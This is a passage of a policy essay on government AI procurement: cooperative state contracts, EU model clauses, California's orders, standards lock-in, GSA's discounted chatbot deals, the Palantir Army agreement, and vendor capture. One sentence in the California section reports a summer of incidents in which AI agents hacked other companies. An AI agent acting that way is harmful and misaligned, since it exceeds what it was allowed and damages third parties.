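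Other governments share a whole contract, which one state negotiates for the rest. NASPO ValuePoint, run by the association of state procurement officials, is the main organiser of these cooperative contracts in the United States. It accounts for more than four in five of the 621 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center collected for *Outsourced & Automated* (2023). American states' AI purchasing is therefore much less fragmented than fifty separate purchasing offices would suggest.

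This should make a good clause easy to spread, because the lead state only has to negotiate it once. In practice there have been few good clauses to spread. The contracts that Kim and Kesari found to be mostly boilerplate include those of Utah, which led many of the ValuePoint deals. The 215 contracts contained about 200 provisions on transparency, such as audit rights, 113 on cybersecurity, and 90 on fairness or accountability, so well over half of the contracts had no provision on fairness or accountability.

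The two kinds of cooperation also conflict. Johnson and colleagues found that a city joining another government's contract often doesn't renegotiate it, so the city misses the chance to add the coalition's terms. In February 2025 the coalition opened a shared hub for AI contracts with Pavilion, a company that helps governments find contracts to reuse (Andrews (2025), in *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). Coalition members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts by that August. The hub will improve safety if those contracts already contain audit and testing terms; otherwise it will help cities sign contracts without those terms more quickly.

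Security certification is an example of what a better arrangement could look like. GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly called StateRAMP, gives state and local governments a shared version of the federal system for approving cloud services. An outside assessor checks a product against security controls from NIST's catalogue, and any participating government can rely on the result. A vendor that lacks a required control has to add it to win approval. This can improve the product for other customers too, since most vendors will not want to run a second, less secure version. But the controls cover things like encryption and who can log in, so a triage model could pass every one of them and still miss one emergency in ten. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies nevertheless treat security certificates as a general sign of quality, because there is no comparable certificate for bias or for how a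 model behaves.

### The blank pages in Europe's model clauses

The European Union went further than American cities in writing common terms. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for "high-risk" AI, a category that the EU's AI Act defines by use, and a lighter version for other AI. They are voluntary, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a notice that it is a working document, not an official position.

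The clauses repeat the duties in the AI Act as promises from the supplier to the buyer. For example, they require a high-risk system to be accurate, but leave the required level of accuracy to an annex, which is blank. The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells points this out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, and calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". A hospital that used them to buy a triage tool would still have to write the 5% cap itself and define what the 5% is a percentage of.

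He expects buyers to fill the blanks by pointing to technical standards, in which industry has a large say, or by asking bidders what accuracy they propose. Either way, the buyer accepts a rule that someone else set. The few buyers with enough expertise to write good annexes would probably have written similar clauses anyway. His criticism is fair for accuracy, since leaving it blank doesn't help buyers, but it is weaker for record-keeping or audit rights, where a small town gains something from wording it could not have drafted itself.

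Leaving a blank was also sensible if the alternative was one number for every AI system in Europe. But the clauses could have come with worked examples for different types of product, such as a test method and a range of miss rates for triage tools. Sanchez-Graells recommends building a library of such examples, and warns that it would take significant investment. Nobody seems to have published a count of the buyers that use the clauses, or an example of a vendor that changed a product because of them.

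### Do state and local budgets add up to power?

The total spending of American state and local governments is a poor guide to their influence over AI vendors, which care only about what these governments might spend on their products. A common argument for acting together is that state and local governments outspend Washington, and in total they do. In the national accounts for 2024, they spent about $3 trillion on staff, goods, services and investment, against a little under $2 trillion for the federal government. But much of the $3 trillion pays teachers, police officers and other employees, and much of the rest goes to things like roads and buildings.

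That amount is far smaller. According to Kim and Kesari, the ten biggest vendors in EPIC's dataset together held state AI contracts worth up to $715 million, and the average contract lasted seven years, which is roughly $10 million a year for each vendor. The dataset dates from 2023 and misses many purchases, so the figure today is probably several times higher. Still, some of the vendors that appear repeatedly, such as Deloitte and Accenture, have revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year.

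Even the 2023 figure would be enough to pay for some testing. At a 15% profit margin, $71.5 million in contracts brings a vendor nearly $11 million in profit. If every state were sure to leave without a $3 million test package, the vendor would do better to pay for it. If the chance of their leaving is only one in five, the vendor's expected loss is about $2 million, and it does better by refusing. The states are held back more by the weakness of their threat to leave than by the size of their budgets. Their contracts run for years, and their reviewers often can't block a purchase. Each state also has its own purchasing law and officials, so a vendor that refuses one state's demand has little reason to expect the other forty-nine to leave too.

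A promise by twenty states to buy only chatbots that have passed a shared test would probably influence vendors more than a questionnaire from 900 agencies that will buy the product anyway. The promise would most affect companies that sell only to governments, and would have very little effect on a developer like Anthropic, which in March expected the whole public sector to bring in under 3% of its revenue.

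### California as a buyer and as a lawmaker

California has the best chance of any state of influencing vendors on its own. On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26*, calling public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available" for shaping markets. The order gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Vendors would "attest to and explain" how they prevent misuse of their technology, including illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

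Vendors may not need to leave California's market over Newsom's AI order, because it asks for self-attestation and most large vendors already publish misuse policies that they could submit. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, argued that they could not afford to leave. The law firm Akin (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to revisit existing contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes it as "legally modest".

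The recommendations were due on July 28. In September, Newsom signed another AI order, *Executive Order N-9-26*, which listed the guidelines and pilots from his 2023 AI order but no certifications from his March order.

The September order was mostly about law. After a summer of incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, Newsom asked officials whether the state should require large developers to accept outside auditors in their labs and have their safety reports independently verified. In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so the state can regulate them even if it buys little from them.

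The two approaches could support each other. Earlier in September Newsom had signed a law to certify organisations that review AI models and systems for safety risks, and officials must publish the certification criteria by May 1, 2027. If these organisations assess ordinary products as well as the most advanced models, a town in Ohio could ask a vendor for one of their reports without hiring its own testers or passing its own AI law.

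The March order also challenged the federal government's use of purchasing. Less than a month after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Newsom told California's chief information security officer to review any new federal labels of this kind. If the officer finds one improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* suggests that California could become an alternative customer for vendors that the federal government shuts out. Dispersed buying is most useful in cases like this, because a vendor that refuses one government's terms can still sell to another. But California could replace only a small part of the lost business, and it can't protect a vendor from losing defence contractors as customers.

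In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of those laws but exempt the states' own purchasing and use of AI. Kim and Kesari, who want states to rely more on contracts, warn about proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules. A broadly worded moratorium could also cover purchasing terms.

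The courts have usually let a state choose its suppliers much as a private customer would, but not when it uses its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already covers. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had already set its own sanctions. In his March order, Newsom asks officials how to avoid contracts with companies that courts have found to have violated privacy or civil liberties. A vendor could challenge such a rule on similar grounds where a federal law covers the same conduct. A requirement to test the product the state is buying is much easier to defend, because it concerns the state's own purchase and not the company's conduct elsewhere.

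## Do one buyer's standards become outdated and hard to leave?

If twenty states promised to buy only chatbots that had passed a shared test, they would probably need a different test after a few model releases. Changing it could be hard because all twenty would have to switch together. This is standards lock-in, the continued use of a standard after better ones exist, and it has a different cause from vendor lock-in.

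Standards lock-in comes mostly from network effects, which arise when something becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose ten hospitals use the same test for their triage software so they can compare results, and then a better test appears that would be worth $300,000 a year to each. A hospital that switched alone would lose the comparison with the other nine and pay $600,000 for its own round of testing, leaving it $300,000 worse off. So none of them switches, although together they would gain $3 million a year if they all did. A central buyer can move all ten on the same day, but it can also keep them all on the old test if its staff are slow or attached to it.

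Vendor lock-in comes from switching costs, such as moving data, retraining staff and getting new approvals. Switching would cost the ten hospitals in the earlier example $20 million, or $2 million each, which is $400,000 a year over a five-year contract. If their vendor and an equally good rival both charged each hospital $2 million a year, the vendor could raise its price by up to 20%, or refuse a safety clause worth $400,000 a year to each hospital, before switching made sense.

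### Ada, OSI and South Korean banking

In the early 1980s American defence projects used more than 450 programming languages. The Pentagon commissioned a common one, Ada, and in 1983 told contractors to use it for new mission-critical systems. From 1991 a law required it for all the department's software where it was cost-effective. By 1996 the number of languages had fallen to 37, so the mandate partly worked. But the commercial software market had outgrown the military one, and commercial programmers had chosen C and C++. Tools and trained staff for those languages became cheaper and easier to find, and defence managers kept asking for waivers. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a US National Research Council report, advised keeping the requirement only for warfighting software, where it judged Ada better than the alternatives. The Pentagon dropped the requirement altogether in April 1997.

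Ada had stayed reasonably current, with a major revision in 1995, but revising the language could not produce enough programmers who wanted to use it.

The government's networking rule lasted a shorter time. In the 1980s international standards bodies were designing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. From August 1990 federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network products. But many agencies and universities already ran the internet protocols, known as TCP/IP, which came with a popular version of Unix. Vendors agreed to the requirement and added OSI to their products to sell to the government, but it made little difference because many agencies bought OSI and kept using TCP/IP. In 1995 NIST changed the rule to accept other protocols.

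TCP/IP, which won, had itself spread partly through a mandate. In March 1982 the Pentagon made it the standard for military networking, and computers on the Pentagon's research network, the ARPANET, had to switch by January 1, 1983. A computer that switched early would have had trouble reaching the others, so few operators were eager to go first. The network's managers turned off the old protocol for one day in mid-1982 and for two days that autumn to warn those who had not switched. Most of the network's few hundred computers had switched within months of the deadline.

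This mandate had two advantages over the OSI rule. Engineers had already run TCP/IP on real networks for several years, whereas much of OSI had not yet been implemented when the government committed to it. The Pentagon also controlled the whole network, so it could make everyone switch at once. A federal purchasing rule couldn't force the universities and companies that exchanged data with agencies to switch.

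South Korea took longest to drop its rule. In the late 1990s, US export controls kept strong encryption out of browsers sold abroad, so a Korean agency developed its own cipher, SEED, which banks supplied through browser add-ons. The United States relaxed the controls in January 2000, and strong encryption was soon built into every browser. But Korean financial rules still required customers to approve payments with government-accredited certificates, which depended on the same kind of add-on. After Netscape declined, those add-ons worked only in Internet Explorer. People using other browsers mostly could not bank online, and in 2007 officials warned that upgrading to Windows Vista might cut users off from online services. Customers also got used to installing whatever a website asked them to, which is a poor security habit. The government ended the certificate requirement for online shopping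 in 2014 and for banking in 2015, and the certificates lost their special legal status in December 2020.

The Korean requirement was a regulator's rule, not a purchase condition, so it covered every bank. It lasted about 15 years. The Ada mandate covered defence contractors and lasted 14 years, and the OSI rule covered federal purchases and lasted five. Three cases can't establish that broader mandates last longer, but there is a plausible reason they might. People outside the two American mandates kept using alternatives, and officials could see from how well those worked what they were missing. Korean officials had no domestic bank customers outside the rule to compare with. A central AI buyer might therefore benefit from leaving some of its members free to use a different test.

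### Which requirements age best?

AI requirements can go out of date much faster than these did. GSA announced its first government-wide ChatGPT deal on August 6, 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. When GSA and OpenAI replaced that deal 13 months later, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra.

Fixed tests become outdated partly because models learn to pass them. On MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. A buyer who required 60% would have excluded every model in 2020 but none of the leading ones by March 2023. Published test questions also end up in the text that developers use to train new models, so a model's score can rise without it getting better at the buyer's work.

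A test of fixed size can also become too small as models improve. With the statistical error rates assumed in the earlier GSA example, about 155 questions are enough to distinguish a model that fails 20% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, but distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 1,800. If a contract specifies a 200-question test, that test will therefore stop reliably distinguishing products as they improve, even if the questions stay secret and relevant.

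A clause that names a test ("at least 90% on benchmark X") becomes outdated fastest. A clause that names a process, such as having outsiders try to break each new version before release, continues to apply whenever the model changes. But a vendor can follow a process badly and still comply, and buyers can stop reading the reports it produces. Most digital tools in English hospitals lack safety cases, which a compulsory process should have produced.

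The 5% cap on missed emergencies stays useful longest because it specifies a result for patients, and it means the same thing for a rule-based program and a language model. The Pentagon could have set this kind of requirement for its software by limiting the number of faults or the cost of maintenance instead of choosing the programming language.

A required result can become too easy to achieve, though. If the best triage tools come to miss only 1% of emergencies, a 5% cap offers little protection. Japan's Top Runner programme deals with this in energy efficiency by basing each new target on the best product on the market. A hospital group could reset its cap each year to the miss rate of the second-best approved tool. That would keep at least two suppliers eligible and prevent one unusual product from setting the cap.

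The hospitals would also need recent cases to measure the result on, so somebody has to keep writing tests. One workable arrangement is to put the cap and the duty to be tested in the contract, and the test itself in an annex that the central body can replace on, say, 60 days' notice. NIST revised its list of secure Windows settings in much this way after agencies reported problems. Vendors will reasonably want a limit on how much harder the test can get, because they can't price an open-ended promise.

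### Expiry dates and retests

An expiry date forces officials to look at a requirement again. OMB's neutrality memo has one, though GSA's clause does not.

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and banks copied it. The standard was due for review every five years. Officials renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993, despite warnings that its keys were too short, and in 1993 they had no approved replacement ready. In 1998 a campaign group spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that found a key in 56 hours. By then NIST was running an open competition for a successor. It accepted 15 candidates, cryptographers around the world tried to break them, and in 2001 NIST published the winner as the Advanced Encryption Standard. It withdrew the old standard in 2005, 28 years after its adoption.

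The reviews achieved little until somebody had built an alternative. A central AI tester could avoid that delay by developing next year's test while this year's is in force, then running both for a few months so that buyers can compare old and new scores. Review dates would also have to suit the pace of AI development. OpenAI's new agreement with GSA runs for 27 months and, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), includes a checkpoint after one year. GSA could use that checkpoint to rerun its safety tests.

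GSA's clause includes a right to retest, which is more useful than an expiry date because an agency can retest whenever the model changes. But a bad result matters only if the agency can do without the product.

### Chatbots for a dollar

OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating with software makers on behalf of the whole government. Before OneGov, agencies paid $191 per user per year for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Under the deal GSA (2025) announced in August 2025, an agency paid $1 for a year, regardless of how many staff it had. Google then offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency, and GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok at $0.42.

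GSA (2025) also offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. FedScoop later reported the price as $1 per user. If $1 covered a whole agency, the liability cap in GSA's clause, which is 25% of the order, would be 25 cents.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI counted more than a million users across federal, state and local government. GSA (2026) later put the savings from AI deals at about $1.4 billion. That figure is hard to take literally, because giving ChatGPT to all 3.5 million employees GSA now counts would have cost about $670 million at the old price. The total presumably includes several products at full price for the same people, which few agencies would have bought.

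Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticised GSA's neutrality clause, warned in a March 2026 paper that the real costs would come later. She doubted that agencies would become technically tied to one product, but she expected "behavioral lock-in", in which staff build habits and projects around a chatbot and resist switching. Federal purchasing rules already warn against sellers that bid below cost to win initial business. Tillipman concluded that agencies should secure their terms before adopting the tools, because their bargaining power "will not survive renewal".

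The three best-known deals were due to end on September 30, 2026. In August GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about what would replace them.

| Product | First price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | From October 2026, 50% off usage, until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | One more month at that price, then 40% off usage |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | The same price, extended twice, now to February 28, 2027 |

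The new ChatGPT and Claude deals charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that analysts find usage-based costs hard to predict, because a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. If an agency with the 50% discount pays only for usage, it would pay more than the old $191 subscription once its average employee used about $32 worth of tokens a month at list prices, which the vendor sets.

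Agencies got better terms than Tillipman's warning might suggest. They have no minimum order, so they can stop using either product without a penalty, and GSA reports that the ChatGPT deal includes its AI terms. Google, a third vendor, was still willing to sell Gemini for almost nothing (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Competition among the three vendors probably did more to hold prices down than GSA's size did. GSA has kept some bargaining power so far, though agencies have been paying for their usage for only about two months. Agencies now also pay to compare products, because GSA has begun charging for its USAi platform (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

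The ban on Claude in early 2026 was an unplanned test of how easily the government could stop using a vendor. GSA restored Claude to its contracts a month later, after a court order on March 26 (GSA, 2026). The month was probably an inconvenience for civilian agencies that used Claude alongside two or three other chatbots.

Replacing Claude was harder for the military. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing a different model was simple. But staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and a replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, also warned that every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so operators who had learned to watch for Claude's would keep looking for those while its replacement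 made others. A hospital that replaces a triage tool because it misses strokes should therefore expect its nurses to be worse at catching the new tool's errors for a while.

Taking a chatbot away can also push people toward tools that no contract covers. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An agency that suspends a product on safety grounds needs an approved substitute ready the same day.

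### Seventy-five Palantir contracts become one

On July 31, 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 contracts (15 prime and 60 related) into a single ten-year agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. The Army wanted faster deliveries and an end to the fees that resellers and prime contractors add when they pass software on, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army* (2025). The Army estimates in *Smarter Acquisition* that its first enterprise contracts could together save up to $5.3 billion. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, expected to sign many more, according to Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

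The agreement commits the Army to less than its spending ceiling. The Army decides on funding separately for each order, and an official described buying the software "a la carte" in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). The Army could also add a testing requirement to each order.

The Army already depended on Palantir before the merger, since the company was the main contractor or a subcontractor on the merged contracts. Someone negotiating one of the 75 separate agreements had little reason to notice how much the Army was buying in total. The merged agreement lets a single office see that total, ask for a volume discount and insist on the same tests everywhere.

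Rivals, however, lose many chances to compete. If the 75 contracts had each run for five years, about 15 a year would have come up for renewal, and a competitor could have won one and built a record from there. Now the main chance comes in July 2035. The merged agreement itself drew one bid, according to the contract notice reproduced in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir’s Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025).

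A year later the Pentagon went further and ordered defence agencies, in an August memo, to find uses for Palantir's software, with up to $244 million to pay for them (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*). The memo did not give the justifications that the law normally requires for buying without competition. Defense Department officials left many questions about it unanswered (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). When headquarters chooses a supplier before its agencies have found a use for the product, an agency that finds a fault has little chance of changing the decision.

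### Separate buyers get stuck too

Defenders of central buying can fairly reply that small buyers become just as dependent, one at a time and with less warning. Laura Stanton, who was running GSA's purchasing arm, argued in 2026 that fragmented purchasing leaves agencies with duplicate contracts, different terms and less leverage. The best evidence for her side is a giveaway from before OneGov.

In 2021, after a run of foreign cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies to help secure the government. Microsoft offered agencies its advanced security features free for up to a year, and consultants to install them. The licence that normally included those features cost nearly 60% more than the one most agencies had. Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to keep paying because undoing the installation would take so much work. They had also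 advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products. The Defense Department, which had resisted the upgrade for years because of its cost, began paying when the free period ended, and so did many civilian agencies. Microsoft replied that it had acted at the administration's request and that agencies were free to choose other vendors.

Each agency accepted the offer on its own, and a White House official later insisted that the decisions belonged solely to the agencies. Much of the government became more dependent on one company, though nobody had decided that it should. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, sees the same pattern in the OneGov prices. The two cases are similar, but OneGov had a public end date, a single office responsible for what came next, and several competing products on similar terms.

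Fragmented procurement protects buyers from vendor lock-in only if they choose different vendors, and Microsoft's federal customers did not. A central buyer can keep several vendors just as well. GSA did this with its chatbots, though the Army did not with its data platform. Fragmentation helps more against lock-in to a standard, because some buyers will usually be using a newer test, or no test, and others can see how well that works.

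A central buyer can also pay to stay able to switch vendors. The vendor in the ten-hospital example would supply the $3 million test package only if it saw more than a 60% chance of losing the hospitals' $5 million. Suppose each hospital spent $50,000 a year to keep a second triage tool connected to its records in shadow mode, so that it could switch within a week. Together they would spend $500,000 a year to make their threat to leave believable. A single hospital that did this would still be too small a customer to get the package. The second tool would also help with monitoring, because if the two tools began to disagree more often after an update, the hospitals would know which patients' records to check first.

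## Is a single buyer easier for vendors to capture than many small ones?

A central office that can afford to keep a second vendor on standby is also more valuable for the first vendor to capture. Economists have mostly studied this problem in regulators. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. His example was US limits on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion a year. That was about $25 each, too little for most people to fight over, while the oil companies had a strong incentive to lobby.

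Stigler expected industries to prefer protection from new rivals to government subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. In the early 1930s, US states limited the weight of trucks. He found tighter limits where railways relied on short trips, on which trucks could beat them. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The rule looked like an engineering standard, but it protected the railways. A large AI developer might similarly try to keep out rivals by lobbying to make an expensive safety test compulsory.

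Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explained capture through information. An agency usually knows more about a firm than the officials above it do, so it can help the firm by keeping quiet. Suppose a tester finds that a triage tool misses 9% of emergencies, and fixing it would cost the vendor $3 million. The vendor would gain by offering the tester anything worth less than that, such as a future job, to call the result inconclusive. The tester's superiors can't punish a lie they can't detect, but they can make it less valuable to the vendor, for instance by paying part of the repair costs. Laffont and Tirole concluded that organisations respond to this risk by reducing what interest groups stand to gain from a decision. But a vendor that expects help with repairs has less reason to build the tool well.

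### One large target or many small ones

In the earlier ten-hospital example, the vendor makes $0.5 million in profit from each hospital, so it would spend at most that much to win over one hospital, but up to $5 million to win over a body that decides for all ten. The larger sum could pay for lobbyists, free pilots and well-paid jobs for former officials.

Misleading ten separate hospitals is not ten times as hard as misleading one, though, because the vendor can send them all the same flattering accuracy report. Many city buyers already accept vendors' statements because they have nobody who can check them, but a central body can spread the cost of hiring an expert.

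A large contract also gives losing vendors a reason to look for favouritism. In 2018 the Pentagon planned to give one company a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Oracle sued, partly because an official had worked on the project between two jobs at Amazon. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that he had broken ethics rules but had not affected the outcome. Microsoft won the contract, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. A losing vendor is unlikely to spend years in court over a city's $50,000 chatbot, so favouritism in small contracts is less likely to come to light.

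Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, modelled a similar question for elected governments. In their model, a lobby of rich citizens funds election campaigns, which sway voters who know little about policy. Local governments are easier to capture if people follow national politics more closely than local politics and the rich find it harder to organise nationally. But national parties can spend the lobby's money wherever voters are least informed, which makes each dollar more effective. In that case, the national government is less captured than governments in the most unequal districts, which have the most uninformed voters, and more captured than those in the most equal ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that the answer depends on the setting and that researchers have to measure it.

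If AI buyers are similar, a central body would be harder to mislead than a hospital with no technical staff, but it might be easier to influence than the most careful hospital.

### Free upgrades, advice and standards

The free security offer that left many federal agencies dependent on Microsoft began as a request from the White House. According to ProPublica's 2024 investigation, the administration wanted the company to add its advanced security tools to agencies' existing licences. An executive said Microsoft would not consider giving the tools away permanently, so the company offered them free for a limited period and added $150 million in technical services.

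A proposal that ProPublica saw would have given Microsoft's consultants desks and phones inside agencies, and access to the agencies' networks. One Microsoft representative told officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs that the company was "working in conjunction with the White House", which probably made the offer look safer than an ordinary sales pitch. A Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which customers would start paying when the free period ended.

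Federal rules generally bar gifts from contractors. Microsoft treated the software as a 100% discount on existing contracts and signed agreements stating that it would receive no payment for the consulting. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the offer might still break the gift rule, though he knew of no case that had interpreted it that way. The agencies got better security tools soon after serious attacks, and Microsoft maintains that they kept the tools because they worked well.

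Vendors can also influence buyers through technical advice. Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that companies selling digital identity systems persuaded many governments to adopt their vision, even though designs that better protected privacy were available. He blames officials who relied on vendors' expertise instead of working out what they needed, but he doesn't trace any particular requirement to a vendor's advice. Such advice sometimes helps. A Ford engineer suggested the government's airbag order in 1983, and the government had its own crash investigators to check how well the airbags worked.

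Some vendors help write the standards that buyers rely on. In 2005 Massachusetts decided that state offices should save documents in open formats, which Microsoft Office did not then support. Microsoft proposed its own format as an international standard. In 2007 Sweden's standards body cancelled its vote on the proposal, officially because one participant had voted twice. Many Microsoft partners had joined the committee just before the vote, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered some of them marketing support for taking part. Massachusetts accepted Microsoft's format the same year. A buyer that requires AI vendors to meet an industry standard similarly trusts whoever wrote it, and a large developer can afford to send people to every standards meeting.

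### A reviewer overruled by its customers

The US government reviews the security of cloud services through FedRAMP, a GSA programme that began in 2011 so that one review could serve every agency. In March 2026 ProPublica reported how FedRAMP came to approve GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data.

The Justice Department did its own review and approved GCC High in early 2020. Other agencies could then use it while FedRAMP finished its review. FedRAMP's staff asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. Reviewers recalled that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details, but Microsoft never supplied enough. Microsoft's representative replied that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

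Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. A second team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway that December, with a warning to buyers. According to the team's summary, a refusal would have affected several agencies that already used the product.

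Microsoft had also hired the outside firms that assessed GCC High. A former reviewer said two of these firms privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, officially recommended the product, and denies that it would approve anything it couldn't fully check. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticise their clients in official reports.

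Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High and pressed FedRAMP to do the same, joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft said there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the approval. This evidence doesn't meet the strict test of capture in the opening section, which requires the industry to intend the result. Rogers had another motive for wanting FedRAMP's approval, because the department could not easily stop using GCC High and she would have taken the blame if hackers had broken into it after FedRAMP refused to approve it.

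The central reviewers were harder to convince than the Justice Department, but they had less power than the agencies that already depended on the product. If no agency had been allowed to use GCC High before the reviewers had decided, a refusal would have hurt only Microsoft. A central AI tester could avoid this problem by limiting unapproved products to small trials with an end date.

### When officials change jobs

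Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, pleaded guilty in 2004 to discussing a job at Boeing while negotiating with the company over tanker aircraft. She later admitted favouring Boeing in other deals. When one person has that much authority, a single job offer can affect several contracts.

Her case seems to be unusual. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, looked for former staff of 187 US agencies among more than 420,000 people in top jobs at nearly 13,000 firms. A firm should win more contracts before it hires an official if the two are trading contracts for jobs, and more afterwards if it hires the official for expertise. They found that firms became almost twice as likely to win contracts after the hire, and found no systematic sign of illegal trades.

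The expertise still cost taxpayers money. Contracts that firms won after hiring a former official were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. Emery and Faccio estimate the cost at nearly $30 billion from 2000 to 2018, or about $1.6 billion a year, which is a small share of federal contract spending. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so project complexity doesn't explain it. But some firms may have hired former officials because they already planned to seek more government work, which would make the officials look more influential than they were.

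*The Value of Revolving Doors in Public Procurement* (Barbosa and Straub, 2015) linked more than two million purchases of medical supplies in Brazil to the careers of the officials and company staff involved. A public body paid 13% less to a supplier that would later hire one of its officials. The discount persisted after electronic auctions made it harder to leak information to a favoured bidder, so Barbosa and Straub think officials were driving hard bargains to impress future employers.

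Barbosa and Straub estimate that, overall, employees' moves from government to suppliers cut spending by about 3.5%, and moves in the other direction raised it by 1.3%. The savings came only from career civil servants, as prices rose after political appointees moved to a supplier. When employees moved from a supplier to a public body, the body bought more from their old firm, at the same price or a higher one.

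The two studies are hard to compare because one covers company executives in the United States and the other covers ordinary staff buying standard medical goods in Brazil. An AI tester who wants a job at a developer might try to impress it by finding faults that other testers miss, or might avoid annoying it. Neither study can show which is more likely, because both measure contracts and prices rather than the quality of inspection.

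Central testing creates an extra risk. If a single secret test decides what every agency can buy, a former tester who knows the questions is very valuable to a vendor. The testing body would have to replace the questions whenever someone who had seen them left.

### Does central buying reduce corruption?

The best evidence comes from Italian health care. Baldi and Vannoni's *The Impact of Centralization on Pharmaceutical Procurement Prices* compared what 52 public buyers paid for 116 hospital drug items between 2009 and 2012. Regional bodies paid about 20% less than local health authorities that bought alone, and groups of authorities that bought together paid about 8% less. Where corruption was high or institutions were weak, regional bodies saved between 40% and 60%. In the best-governed areas, regional bodies saved about 5% and groups of authorities saved nothing.

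Ferraresi, Gucciardi and Rizzo (2021), in *Savings from public procurement centralization in the healthcare system*, found the same pattern in total spending. They compared Italian regions that already had a central purchasing body with regions that did not, which was possible because regions created these bodies in different years. Health spending per person fell by 2 to 8%, without a significant cut in services. The saving came only from areas with weak institutions.

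These results suggest that local buyers are easier to corrupt, but badly governed areas probably also have less skilled officials. Baldi and Vannoni measured corruption partly by crimes against public administration and by councils dissolved over mafia infiltration, not by bribes in drug purchases. Bandiera and colleagues, in the Consip study discussed earlier, attributed most of the waste in Italian purchasing to incompetence. Central buying would help with either corruption or incompetence.

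Hungary shows the risk of centralized procurement when the central government itself favours certain companies. By one estimate, politically favoured companies won 50 to 60% of the central government contracting market in Hungary, compared with 10% in Britain. In 2022 the European Commission listed serious deficiencies in how Hungary awarded framework agreements among the problems that endangered EU money. The OECD has urged the Hungarian government to study how its central purchasing bodies affect competition.

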